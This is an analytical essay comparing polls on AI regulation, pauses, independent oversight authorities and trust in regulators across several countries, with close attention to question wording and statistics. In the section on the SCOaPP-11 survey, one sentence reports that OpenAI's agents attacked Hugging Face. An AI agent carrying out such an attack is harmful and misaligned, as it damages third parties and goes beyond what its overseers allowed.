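The next question in the Google survey supports this reading. 58% of Americans said that technology companies were introducing AI irresponsibly and not considering the consequences, while 36% said that the companies were acting responsibly. Since 53% had just chosen innovation, at least 11% of the American sample must have both preferred innovation and considered the companies irresponsible. These people wanted the scientific advances but are unlikely to have endorsed the way companies were developing AI.

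Google, which paid for the survey, develops AI and would have to comply with any regulation of it. The survey's question connects innovation with medicine and regulation with the protection of industries, which suits Google's interests, whether or not anyone chose the words for that reason. YouGov published its September results to promote a new monthly polling service, so it stood to gain from publicity but not from either answer. Google's sponsorship is a good reason to read the wording closely, but it does not make the numbers false, and Ipsos published the full questionnaire, which makes the comparison possible.

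The two surveys' questions differ in several phrases, so comparing their results cannot show how much each phrase affected the answers. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning respondents in one survey to different versions of the question, such as two that differ only in whether they say "industries" or "the public".

Germany has the lowest support for regulation of the four countries in both surveys, despite their different wording. It is 7 points below the next country even in the Ipsos survey, which had no "don't know" option, so indecision alone does not explain Germany's lower support. National habits in answering surveys could still affect both results. Differences between countries may be more stable than the percentages, which depend heavily on what the pollster says regulation is for.

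### Which costs people accept

Each trade-off question tests only the drawback it mentions. YouGov also asked whether governments should enforce rules on large technology companies even at the risk of annoying Donald Trump, or soften their approach to improve relations with him. English and colleagues report that respondents preferred enforcement by 75% to 9% in Britain, 64% to 11% in Germany and 43% to 29% in Romania. Compared with the question about slower AI, support was 12 points lower in Romania but 5 points higher in Germany. English and colleagues point out that Trump's unpopularity probably contributed to these results. Respondents who dislike him may not mind annoying him.

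Americans split similarly when asked about a different trade-off. In YouGov's survey, 84% of Americans who chose a side preferred regulation. In the Fox News question about staying ahead of China, which Balara reported, respondents favored caution by eight to two. The questions are not equivalent, but the results suggest that the American majority does not depend on YouGov's phrasing.

The most secure finding from YouGov's question is that few people put free development first when it comes with no promised benefit, from 8% in Britain to 20% in Romania. Opposition to a particular safety rule could be higher. The Ipsos results suggest that many people who prefer regulation in general also care a great deal about medical progress, and some of them might object to a rule that delayed a treatment.

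The majority for regulation also does not show how much delay people would accept. Someone willing to wait one month for a safety test would give YouGov the same answer as someone willing to wait ten years. Neither firm mentioned pre-release testing, independent oversight or a power to block a release in these questions. To measure support for a specific practice, a pollster would have to name both the practice and its drawback, for instance independent tests that delay each new model by six months.

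Many of the 78% of Britons who chose regulation may have accepted slower AI development as a side effect without wanting it as a goal, let alone wanting to ban any form of AI. YouGov has asked Britons about bans in separate polls.

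## Britain, Germany and others: slowing, pausing or banning development

ControlAI, a non-profit focused on AI risks, commissioned one of these British polls from YouGov, which surveyed 2,344 adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025. Perrigo (2025) reported in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* that 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. Sixty percent favored banning the development of "smarter-than-human" AI.

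### From proof of safety to a ban

ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) gives figures for several other demands put to the same sample. The AI Safety Institute in the table is a British government body that tests AI models but cannot force companies to change them.

| Demand | Support |
|---|---|
| Developers must prove safety before release | 87% |
| The AI Safety Institute must test advanced models | 82% |
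| Companies are legally accountable for harm from AI | 82% |
| Large clusters of computing power are monitored | 76% |
| No AI that can escape its environment | 75% |
| The AI Safety Institute becomes a regulator | 74% |
| A halt to the "quick development" of superintelligence | 73% |
| Developers need a license | 71% |
| No AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful | 63% |
| No smarter-than-human AI | 60% |

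The margin of error is about ±2 points, so the order of neighboring items in the middle of the table means little. The drop from top to bottom is much too large to be due to chance. At least 27% of the sample supported proof of safety but not the ban on smarter-than-human AI.

One likely reason is that a safety requirement lets good products through, and people know such requirements from medicines and cars. The law would also apply at release, whereas the ban would stop a company from building the system even for research. Someone who hopes that very capable AI will cure diseases can support the law without giving up that hope.

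Severity alone does not explain the order, though. A ban on AI that can escape its environment was 12 points more popular than a ban on AI that can improve itself, and at least as popular as licensing, which would let approved developers continue. Escape sounds like a malfunction that few people would want in a product, whereas self-improvement and superior intelligence sound partly like benefits. In practice the bans may overlap more than their popularity suggests, because a model that is very good at hacking might be able to escape even if it never tried to.

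The policies at the top and bottom of the table could also have similar effects, depending on what counts as proof. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, told Perrigo that superintelligent systems should not be pursued "until we know how to prove that they're safe". If nobody yet knows how, a strict law demanding proof would work much like a ban, and so would the American pause until AI is "proven safe".

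The published descriptions can also be read in other ways. Perrigo describes the 87% as support for a law requiring proof before release, but ControlAI describes it as support for "a safety regime for AI development", which could mean almost any set of rules. The 73% for halting "quick development" is even harder to classify, because people who want either a slowdown or a pause could support it.

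ControlAI had a clear interest in finding high public support. It released the poll alongside a statement in which 16 British lawmakers called for new laws on superintelligent AI, and it concluded that the government had a public mandate for "surgical" regulation of the most capable systems. In its summary, ControlAI says that respondents preferred a supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers" to the "current unregulated approach". If respondents read descriptions like these, the comparison was biased towards the framework. ControlAI's interest is a weaker explanation for how the measures ranked, since it advocates both the most and the least popular ones.

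A 60% majority backed a drastic measure in ControlAI's poll, but respondents judged the ban on its own, and some would presumably have chosen a weaker option if offered one. When the Future of Life Institute offered Americans the option of waiting for proof of safety, only 30% said that developers should never build superhuman AI.

### Accepting a slowdown or asking for one

Later British surveys have mostly asked whether people would accept slower development as a result of regulation. In April 2026, the polling firm Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over for King's College London, and 66% wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development and innovation (King's College London, *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work*, 2026).

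Two professors who worked on the survey interpreted it differently. Elena Simperl, who directs the university's AI institute, said the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to do it better. Bobby Duffy, who directs the university's Policy Institute, said people's instinct was to move more carefully. The 66% figure is consistent with both views, because a respondent could accept slower development reluctantly or welcome it.

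Opinion on the pace of AI development supports Duffy's reading. *UK Compass* reports a December 2025 survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights in which 65% of British adults thought AI was developing too fast and 2% thought it was developing too slowly. In the AP-NORC poll, almost the same share of Americans thought it was developing too fast. Neither figure measures support for a slowdown, though.

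Support is higher when the question mentions safety rather than regulation. *UK Compass* reports that polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in late 2025 that 89% would put safety ahead of speed even if that slowed development, 23 points more than King's College London found for close regulation. Hardly anyone objects to safety, whereas "close regulation" brings to mind officials and paperwork. In *Great (public) expectations*, Imogen Parker (2025) of the Ada Lovelace Institute calls the policy she favors "safe before sale". Her argument is about the conditions for selling a product, so someone can agree with her without wanting research to stop.

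The direction of British opinion on AI regulation depends on which benefit the question sets against it. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), from ITIF, an American think tank that promotes innovation, reported similar levels of support for responsible AI development and for keeping Britain at the frontier of AI. In Google's survey, slightly more Britons favoured innovation than protecting industries. *UK Compass* therefore goes too far in describing British demand for regulation as settled and "not an artefact of how you ask the question".

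The Compass survey set safety against economic opportunity in six policy areas. On four, including independent oversight and child safety, respondents took the protective side by ratios of between three to one and seven to one. But they split almost evenly on digital identity and on sharing patient data from the National Health Service with technology companies to improve services, where the gap was seven points. Britons in this survey weighed caution against a service they use rather than choosing it automatically. Questions about frontier AI rarely involve such a trade-off.

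### Germany: a pause if experts have serious doubts

In September 2026, YouGov asked 2,161 eligible German voters about a temporary pause in developing especially powerful AI systems. The poll was conducted for a digital policy briefing from the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a national newspaper. *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026), a news agency report on the results, has a headline announcing a large majority for a pause, but its summary refers to a slowdown. The figures measure support only for a pause.

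Sixty-four percent supported the pause if experts have serious doubts that the risks can be adequately controlled, 20% opposed it and 17% did not know. Support was higher among older people, and 24% of men opposed the pause, compared with 16% of women. A majority of every demographic group in the results supported it.

Leaving out the undecided, 76% of Germans favored this pause, the same share that had favored ordinary regulation a year earlier. A pause is a much stronger demand than regulation, and the condition probably kept it from being less popular, since opposing this pause means accepting continued development despite the experts' doubts.

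The condition also leaves unclear when the pause would begin. Respondents who thought experts already had serious doubts were supporting an immediate pause, while others may have imagined a future emergency that will never happen. The Future of Life Institute's American poll also found 64% support, but for a different policy, in which the pause would end once advanced AI was proven safe.

News coverage may have raised the German figure. The interviews ran from 11 to 14 September, around the time a former Anthropic researcher said that developers there believed AI could destroy humanity. Amodei published his call for slower progress on the second day. A question about expert doubts would have reminded many respondents of these events, but the size of the effect can't be measured without an earlier poll that used the same wording.

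German support for emergency controls has continued beyond that week. *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), published in November by Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, reports that 92% want an emergency off switch for all AI systems. Almost half fear that AI could wipe out humanity, yet a majority see AI as more of an opportunity than a risk. Bitkom represents technology companies, so it has little reason to exaggerate such fears. Many Germans seem to want a way to stop AI if it becomes dangerous while hoping that nobody will need to use it, which makes the pause result easier to understand.

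The pause poll does not specify who would have to stop. A pause in Germany alone would have little effect on the frontier models that American and Chinese companies develop. Tageblatt's *Umfrage* (2026) reported in October that a large majority of Germans want AI rules that apply worldwide, so many supporters of a pause may have pictured an international one. The pause poll does not show whether they would support a pause that only Germany or Europe observed.

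For Australia, Canada and France, answers to YouGov's question about regulation are a poor substitute for a poll about pausing, because people who accept slower development may not want it to stop. In a June 2026 survey by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Canada, France and Japan, Americans and Canadians were the most negative about whether AI would improve society (GZERO Media, 2026). This does not establish that Canadians would support a pause at least as readily as Germans, because in YouGov's survey how people felt about AI was a weak guide to the policy they preferred.

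### Have people considered what they are supporting?

A skeptic can object that most people who support a pause in a survey have never thought about how long it would last, who would enforce it or what would happen to companies that depend on new models. On this view, they hear that something may be dangerous and agree that it should stop.

King's College London calls British public opinion on AI "highly unsettled". Between a quarter and a third of its respondents chose a neutral answer to general statements about AI, such as whether it is positive for humanity. Duffy added that many people lack firm views or much direct experience of AI's effects. *UK Compass* concludes the opposite, that the British public "has already made up its mind". The two surveys asked about different things. In the Compass survey, 85% wanted stronger laws, and people can be sure they want those while being unsure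 whether AI will turn out well. Still, people who are unsure about AI in general are unlikely to have a considered position on pausing its development.

Concern about AI grew in 2026, which suggests that pollsters no longer create it by asking. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry in September, after a week of warnings about AI. In the same month, Ipsos (2026) reported record levels of anxiety about technology in Britain, although that covers more than AI. In the Public First survey, just over a third of people named AI development among their main worries for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Many described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

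The Public First result is the most relevant of these, because loss of control is the danger that a pause on frontier AI is meant to address. However, respondents' concern was not entirely unprompted, since they were ranking concerns in a survey that included AI. Other worries that rose in 2026 point toward other policies. Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* found that one in three British adults, and nearly half of those under 50, think AI could put their job at risk. A worker with this fear might want a pause, but might equally want the retraining that 53% supported in the King's College London survey.

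Some support also comes from dislike of AI companies, which doesn't require a view on pausing. Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. In ControlAI's poll, 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation. People who dislike or distrust the companies may support almost any restriction on the industry. For example, many Americans supported taking half of the companies' stock when Verasight asked about it.

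The reply therefore answers only part of the objection. People have real worries about AI, and a politician who dismissed the German majority as a product of the questionnaire would be taking a risk. But people can be worried without having an opinion on how long a pause should last or how it should be enforced. Support could fall once a government proposed a particular pause, or rise after a serious accident. Pollsters could learn more by specifying how long a pause would last, who would enforce it and what would be lost, then asking the same people again some months later.

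### AI among other priorities

Even a sincere preference has little political effect if voters care more about other things. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

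This seems to conflict with the Public First result a year later, which covered all five of these countries. Part of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion, but both rankings can also be right, since AI could rank below war and climate change and still rank above immigration and energy security. Public First also asked about the next five years, and people may expect AI to cause more trouble then than it does today.

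People who rank AI as a low priority may still worry about it. In the Seismic survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships between people. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the public sees AI as one of a wider set of pressures that make life less secure. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI may therefore name unemployment as the problem when polled, and a ranking of separate issues would then understate how much AI matters to that person.

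The foundation also tested which warnings about AI would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This was a separate study of 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025, so its results do not describe the other four countries. It used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, which includes human extinction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

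Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and lowest or second lowest in most groups, but ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The message test did not examine these explanations.

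The method makes people choose between messages, so they can't call every one compelling. But the scores are only relative, so extinction warnings could finish last and still persuade many people. Finding a message compelling also takes much less effort than contacting a politician. Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could write on a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average, and a better or worse sentence about extinction could have changed that theme's score too.

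The Seismic Foundation has a stake in the subject. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) describes it as a non-profit that wants to make responsible AI "a human priority", and the report looks for groups ready to take civic action. The foundation gains nothing from finding that AI ranks low, which makes that result more credible. The advice to talk about jobs and children deserves more caution because it comes from people designing a campaign.

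The low score for extinction warnings is compatible with the Bitkom poll, in which almost half of Germans feared that AI could wipe out humanity. People can consider a disaster possible without expecting it soon or seeing anything they could do about it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of respondents are concerned about losing control of AI, and others in which the public considers catastrophe unlikely. Pollsters who ask about a pause have respondents assume that the danger is serious, while message tests measure whether the danger moves people, and threats to their own jobs or their children move them more.

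Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when an issue is not a priority for voters, elites and institutions shape policy more than public opinion does. British policy up to early 2025 fits this account. The Labour Party promised AI rules before the 2024 election, but seven months after it took office, Perrigo reported that the government had repeatedly delayed its AI bill while it tried to restore economic growth. If few of the 87% who want proof of safety vote on the issue, a government can disappoint them without losing many votes.

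## Who should oversee AI: independent authorities and trust in governments

Few voters will read an AI company's safety report or follow a dispute over a test result, so those who want rules have to rely on someone else to apply them. The SCOaPP-11 survey (Societal Challenges, Public Opinion and Public Policies) asked 24,493 people in eleven advanced economies whether an independent authority should do this. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports majority support for the authority in every country. Researchers in Denmark, Britain, Italy and South Korea designed the survey to study views on ageing populations, automation, climate change and other pressures on welfare states, and only a small part of it concerns AI.

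### An independent authority for generative AI

Respondents said how far they agreed that an independent authority should monitor and regulate the development of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, with ChatGPT as the example. Sacchi and Buzzelli put support at around 60% in Italy and South Korea and at more than 80% in Britain. Shin, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Citizen Perceptions of Societal Challenges in Welfare States*, give lower figures of 54% in Italy, 59% in South Korea and 79% in Britain. The difference is probably due to "don't know" answers, since excluding them raises these figures to 61%, 62% and 84%.

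The table shows the ten countries that Shin and colleagues cover, which do not include France. The last column comes from another survey question, on whether most civil servants can be trusted to do what is best for the country.

| Country | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Agree, without "don't know" | Trust civil servants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 79% | 10% | 6% | 84% | 37% |
| Finland | 70% | 15% | 5% | 78% | 57% |
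| Norway | 67% | 17% | 6% | 74% | 53% |
| Poland | 66% | 18% | 7% | 73% | 28% |
| Denmark | 65% | 17% | 7% | 73% | 37% |
| United States | 64% | 19% | 9% | 70% | 44% |
| Germany | 63% | 19% | 11% | 67% | 31% |
| Sweden | 59% | 19% | 9% | 69% | 35% |
| South Korea | 59% | 27% | 10% | 62% | 31% |
| Italy | 54% | 24% | 11% | 61% | 19% |

Hardly anyone opposes the authority. Support is lower in Italy and South Korea mainly because about a quarter of people there neither agreed nor disagreed. 44% of Britons strongly agreed, compared with 17% of South Koreans.

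Support for an independent authority does not come mainly from people who dislike AI. South Koreans were by far the most comfortable with generative AI at work (51%, against an average of 29%), and a majority of them still wanted the authority. The highest earners in South Korea were the most comfortable with the technology and the most likely to want it regulated.

The South Korean figure may be a little too high. YouGov ran the survey on its online panel and could not enforce education quotas in Finland, Norway, Poland and South Korea. Three-quarters of the South Korean sample had a university degree. Support there was 66% among people with a master's degree or doctorate but 50% among those who had not studied beyond high school, so a sample with too many graduates will overstate support unless weighting corrects the imbalance.

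The agree–disagree format is a more serious weakness, because respondents could not say they preferred a ministry, an industry body or the courts. They also had to decide for themselves what "independent" meant. A government ministry is independent of AI companies, while a central bank is usually independent of elected politicians as well. Someone who wanted independence only from companies could give the same answer as someone who insisted on independence from politicians too.

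Opinion may have changed since the interviews, so their dates matter. Sacchi and Buzzelli date the survey to spring 2024 in one place and to "between 2024 and 2025" in another. Both are probably right. The researchers finished the questionnaire in January 2024 and, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Grand challenges and public opinion*, presented preliminary results for ten countries at a conference in late May. France is the eleventh country, so its interviews probably took place later and explain the second description.

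Whichever date is correct, respondents answered well before the political dispute of September 2026. They also answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Sacchi and Buzzelli cite that attack as a reason for the new alarm. Support for a regulator therefore did not depend on these events, but the survey cannot show whether they increased it.

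### Stricter rules when jobs disappear

Sacchi and Buzzelli also examined how strictly people would regulate workplace AI in scenarios that varied whether AI eliminated jobs, whether firms made extra profit and whether new jobs appeared alongside the losses. Demand for strict rules was highest when jobs disappeared and firms made no extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created jobs. Respondents on the left wanted stricter rules than those on the right, but opinions shifted with the scenario across the political spectrum.

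The effect of new jobs is easy to understand, but the effect of profit is more surprising, because one might expect many people to object most when a firm gets richer by dismissing its staff. Respondents may have thought that a more profitable firm would pay more tax or hire again later, or they may have seen no point in automation that eliminated jobs and earned nothing.

Sacchi and Buzzelli conclude that the public cares about how AI's gains and losses are distributed. The profit result fits this conclusion poorly, because the most unequal outcome, in which workers lose and owners gain, did not produce the greatest demand for strict rules. A simpler explanation for both results is that people tolerate harm from a technology more readily when they can see some benefit, even if it goes to somebody else.

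The size of these effects may depend on how respondents saw the scenarios. Shin and colleagues list a grid question, in which respondents rate several items on the same scale, about government regulation of technologies that replace human labor. If the scenarios come from that question, each person could compare them directly, and people who see several versions side by side tend to look for differences. Showing each person one randomly chosen scenario would better estimate how much job losses matter to someone who is not comparing scenarios.

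According to the results, people want strict rules if AI destroys jobs without replacing them, but nobody can know whether it will until firms have used a system for some time. An authority concerned with employment would therefore have to monitor effects after release, while one concerned with weapons or loss of control would have to test the model beforehand, with different staff and powers.

### An authority is not the same as safety testing

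The title of Sacchi and Buzzelli's article contrasts jobs with safety, but the survey can't show how people rank the two. In the questionnaire for the first ten countries, the questions on digital technology cover skills, jobs, personal data, comfort with particular uses and access to devices. None covers testing models, dangerous capabilities or AI that escapes human control.

As with regulation in general, people may have supported the authority for different reasons, and some may not have expected it to inspect frontier models before release. Generative AI is also a much broader category than frontier AI, since it includes even small image generators that run on phones.

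The 64% of Americans who supported the authority did not necessarily support pre-release testing, since a regulator could operate without testing any models and a law could require tests without creating a regulator. The AI Policy Institute's figure for mandatory testing is close, at 71%, but that may be a coincidence. SCOaPP-11 has no comparable figure on testing for Norway, Poland or Italy, so support for an authority in those countries is weak evidence of what people there would think of a testing law.

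### Whom people trust to regulate AI

People can want a regulator without trusting the ones that exist. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* gives the results for those three powers.

| Regulator | Trust (median) | Do not trust (median) |
|---|---|---|
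| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

*AI anxiety* (Combs, 2025) reported that people tended to trust their own countries most on AI, but the median for the EU was only 2 points lower. Trust in the EU also varied widely, from about seven in ten people in Germany and the Netherlands to about four in ten in Greece and Italy and a third or fewer in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil.

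These answers probably reflect a government's general reputation as much as its AI rules. In Poland, 61% of people with a favorable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavorable view. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of the rest. Few respondents can have compared the laws in detail, and they seem to have relied on how much they trusted each power in general.

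Distrust of the United States and China may make it hard for their regulators to reassure the rest of the world about AI. Companies in these two countries develop most frontier models, and their governments have the most direct control over them. But people in 14 of the 25 countries surveyed, including most of the European ones, broadly distrust the United States to regulate AI. Distrust of China is even more common, although Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia are exceptions. Only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese trust China to regulate AI.

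In the Ipsos AI Monitor, an average of 54% of respondents trusted their own government to regulate AI. The figure was 81% in Singapore and 31% in the United States. Pew's overall figure was similar, at 55%, but the similarity means little because the two firms surveyed different sets of countries.

Pew's American figure is higher than Ipsos's, though both are below half. In Pew's survey, 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not, with Republicans more trusting than Democrats. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since Pew asked about the country and Ipsos about the government. "The country" can include courts, states and expert agencies, which people may think better of than the politicians in office. Pew also set a low bar by counting "some" trust as trust.

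Forty-three percent of Americans trusted the EU to regulate AI and 40% did not. They were about as likely to trust the EU as their own government, and less likely to distrust the EU.

### Wanting oversight without trusting the overseers

In the United States, most people want an authority to regulate AI, but fewer than half trust the country to do it. In SCOaPP-11's American sample, 64% supported the authority and 44% trusted civil servants, so at least 20% supported the authority without expressing trust in civil servants. The same calculation gives a minimum of 35% in Italy and 43% in Britain.

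People can want an independent authority to oversee AI and distrust their government to do it without contradicting themselves. They answer a question about an authority by saying what they think should exist, but they answer a question about trust by predicting how well an institution will perform.

People can also distrust the government and still want it to oversee AI because they trust the companies even less. This may be true of many of the Americans who told Verasight that the government should have the final say on safety.

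Worry about AI probably also contributes. Pew found that people who are more concerned than excited about AI generally have less trust in regulators. In Greece, for example, 30% of the mainly concerned trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 62% of the mainly excited. If worried people also want rules the most, the strongest demand for oversight will come from people who have less trust in the institutions that would provide it.

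The survey's other results offer little evidence that people want a body controlled by neither governments nor companies because they distrust both. This explanation is plausible, and if it were right, the word "independent" would be the main reason for the support in SCOaPP-11.

In the table, Finland and Norway have the most trust in civil servants and come second and third in support for an independent authority, while Italy is last on both measures. Britain has the highest support and is close to the average on trust. If distrust of officials drove the demand for an authority, support should instead be highest where trust is lowest. With only ten countries, the pattern could be chance or the result of some other difference between them.

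Results within South Korea also link trust with support. Among people aged 55 and over, 37% trusted civil servants and 67% supported the authority, compared with 27% and 51% of those under 35. South Koreans with a master's degree or doctorate were also more trusting and more supportive than those who left education after high school. Within each group, a distrustful minority could still be the strongest supporters. But trust in public officials seems, if anything, to make people more willing to create another public body.

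### Do people prefer a body outside the state?

To test this preference properly, researchers would have to ask people to choose between an independent authority and a government department with the same powers. The closest evidence is a Gallup survey in the United States, where more people wanted AI systems to be tested before release by independent experts than by the government. Respondents could choose both, so the result does not show how many would reject a government tester. The question was also only about testing, and people who trust experts to examine a model may still want elected officials to decide what happens when it fails.

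Other studies cover related questions but don't offer respondents this choice. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint experiment in seven countries, compared government authority with private authority, and respondents on average preferred government. *Preferences over AI Regulation*, a study in six countries, examines whether support for government rules depends on the risks of AI, the costs of regulation and the available non-government alternatives. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used an American survey to measure trust in the government and in AI companies to control AI, but related that trust to support for slowing or banning AI rather than to a choice of regulator.

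People prefer government to private control, so it is unlikely that most want the state kept out altogether. They may still prefer oversight by experts who work at some distance from politicians, which is how many countries already supervise medicines or banks. But a government must still give such a body its legal powers, fund it and appoint its leaders. Americans who distrust their government may support an independent authority in a survey but change their minds when they learn who will choose its director.

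## Seven countries compared in one experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose between whole proposals for regulating AI, whereas Gallup let people pick several testers. In December 2025, the survey company Dynata ran the experiment on 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. It recruited them from online panels, using quotas for age, gender and education.

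Respondents first said how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Average agreement ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China on a scale from 1 to 7. People who want companies to write the rules and people who want a treaty could both agree with this statement, but the experiment distinguishes between them.

### One pair of proposals

Each respondent compared pairs of imaginary proposals with three features: the aim of the rules, who would develop them, and whether they would apply at the national or international level. Each feature had two options. One pair looked like this:

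| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim: to strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

Here, a respondent who wanted both safety and international rules had to decide which mattered more. A single choice does not show the reason for it, since someone might pick Proposal 1 for its aim, its reliance on government or its national scope. But the survey software drew the features at random for each pair. Over thousands of pairs, safety proposals relied on government as often as on firms, and had national rules as often as international ones. If safety proposals still win more often than innovation proposals, the aim must be the cause.

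Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, which produced about 128,000 choices. A short text before each set listed benefits and dangers. For the workplace, the benefits were higher productivity and economic growth, and the danger was lost jobs. Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

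### What a marginal mean measures

Lundgren and Tallberg report most results as marginal means. The marginal mean of a feature is the share of proposals with that feature that respondents chose, averaged over the proposals' other features. Since respondents had to choose one proposal from each pair, a marginal mean of 50% indicates that the feature made no difference on average.

Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 points. They also favored government over technology firms by roughly 51% to 49%, and international rules over national ones by about the same margin, but these gaps were only about 3 points each.

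The 12-point gap understates how often people preferred safety when they could choose between it and another aim. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim. When that aim was safety, one safety proposal won and the other lost regardless of the respondent's views on safety, which pulls safety's marginal mean toward 50%. In the other 57% of pairs, safety must have won about 61% of the time to produce the marginal mean of 56% (0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 61%).

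Hasty or uncertain answers shrink the measured gap further. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated eight published experiments with American respondents and showed each person one pair of options twice, a few moments apart. People made the same choice only about three times in four. At that rate, about 15% of answers don't match the respondent's preference, and dividing a gap by 0.7 corrects for this. If people in the seven countries were equally inconsistent, the gap on safety would be closer to 18 points. The other gaps would grow in the same proportion, so the aim would still matter about four times as much as who makes the rules.

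A marginal mean of 56% reflects both how many people are on each side and how strongly they feel, so it does not mean that 56% of people prefer safety. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), which uses the same method, warns against reading such figures as majority preferences for this reason. Suppose that 40 people in 100 always choose safety, while the other 60 mildly prefer innovation but care more about the other features, so they choose safety 40% of the time. Safety then wins 64% of the choices between the two aims, although most people prefer innovation.

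The small average preference for government is also less stable than the preference for safety, which hardly changed from one set of proposals to the next. The preference for government was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third sets than in the first, so it must have been close to zero in the first. Respondents began without much of a view on this, though they may have formed one as they went along.

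The aim outweighed the other two features combined. In Lundgren and Tallberg's model, respondents choose national safety rules written by technology firms about 53% of the time, and international innovation rules written by governments about 47% of the time. The most popular combination, international safety rules written by governments, reaches 59%. People who tell pollsters they distrust AI companies may still prefer a company's safety rule to a government's innovation policy.

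All of the options also received average ratings above the middle of the 7-point scale, which Lundgren and Tallberg take as evidence of broad support for regulation. The ratings are weaker evidence than the choices, because no proposal left AI unregulated and a respondent inclined to say yes could rate everything highly. Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to habits in using rating scales.

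### The results by country

Marginal means suit comparisons between countries. The more common measure is the effect of a feature relative to a chosen baseline, and the choice of baseline can make two groups look more or less alike. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) recommended marginal means for this reason. The table gives the more popular option in each country and its lead in percentage points. "Unclear" marks a lead that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

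| Country | Aim | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Safety, 22.2 | Government, 5.2 | International, 3.4 |
| Germany | Safety, 21.0 | Government, 5.7 | International, 4.2 |
| United States | Safety, 16.8 | Government, 2.8 | Unclear (international, 0.4) |
| South Africa | Safety, 14.2 | Unclear (firms, 3.0) | International, 7.0 |
| Brazil | Safety, 9.3 | Firms, 2.6 | International, 4.6 |
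| India | Unclear (safety, 3.0) | Unclear (government, 1.6) | International, 5.4 |
| China | Unclear (safety, 1.3) | Government, 10.5 | National, 4.0 |

Safety clearly leads innovation in five countries. In Britain the lead is 22 points, with respondents choosing safety proposals about 61% of the time and innovation proposals 39%. Germany's lead is nearly as large, although Germans were less keen than Britons on regulation in both YouGov's survey and Google's.

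In China, the *p*-value for the safety lead is 0.072. If Chinese respondents had no preference, chance alone would produce a lead at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time, which is slightly too often to meet the 5% standard. The lead's margin of error is about 1.4 points either way, so the true lead is unlikely to exceed 3 points. That is far below the lead in Brazil, and even further below the lead in Britain. Chinese respondents may slightly prefer safety, but the data rule out a strong preference in this sample.

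India's lead also misses the standard for statistical significance, though Lundgren and Tallberg's main text describes it only as more modest. It is larger than China's but estimated less precisely. Only 5% of the Indian sample, about 107 people, had little schooling, and Dynata gave some respondents weights of up to 17 to make up for missing groups, so a few people can move the national result. Without weights, the safety lead is significant in both countries, but 58% of the unweighted Indian sample are graduates.

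Inattention probably reduced India's figure as well. Before the experiment, an attention check presented as a question about news sources told respondents to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", and 53% of Indians failed it. Even if all of them had chosen between proposals at random, the safety lead among those who passed would be only about 6 points. In China, 31% failed, fewer than in any other country except South Africa, so inattention is a poor explanation for the Chinese result.

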